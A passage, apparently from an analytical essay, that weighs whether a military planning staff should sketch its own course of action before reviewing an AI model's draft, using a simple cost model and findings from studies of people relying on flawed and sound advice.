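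L is higher the later somebody finds the flaw. According to Pitts, a gap that the commander spots in the COA briefing is easy to fix. A gap found in the subordinates' back-briefs is inconvenient, and one found at the rehearsal is awkward and requires a written change to the order. Once the fighting starts, the gap is hard to repair. A staff that will run a good wargame can therefore put a lower value on L than a staff that will skip it, and has less need of a sketch.

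The rule also optimistically assumes that a staff that rejects a flawed draft has something sound to put in its place. Suppose the staff's own COAs are seriously flawed a share s of the time. Catching a bad draft then saves only (1 − s)L on average, and rejecting a good one loses sL. With the other values as before, the gain is 6(1 − s) points and the loss from rejecting sound drafts is 7s points. Drafting first is no longer worthwhile once s passes 46 percent, however quick the sketch, or 27 percent if the sketch takes a full 30 minutes. For the hard-pressed DASH-3 crews, s was 52 percent. A staff that weak at planning would do better to have an experienced officer from outside review the model's draft.

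Researchers have measured a and r, though never for military staffs. In a house-price experiment, Le and colleagues found differences of about 0.21 for flawed advice and 0.07 for sound advice. Replacing the example's invented figures with these allows about 63 minutes for the staff's own draft. But the experiment compared evidence with recommendations, so it fits the questioning workflow better than a staff-first draft. The veterinary radiologists recorded their own answers first, and on the findings with the most certain answers the differences were only 0.04 and 0.02. Those figures allow about 11 minutes, enough for a very short sketch. The radiologists are also a better guide to a practiced staff because they are professionals.

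The only evidence on h comes from the medical experiments, where the differences were at most a minute or two per case. Nobody seems to have measured L, G or c for a planning staff, and no experiment is likely to settle their values, because they depend on the mission. A commander can still judge whether crossing at the wrong site would be five times as bad as passing up a good plan, as in the example, or fifty times as bad. At fifty times, with G left at 20 and the radiologists' small differences, the staff could justify spending more than two hours.
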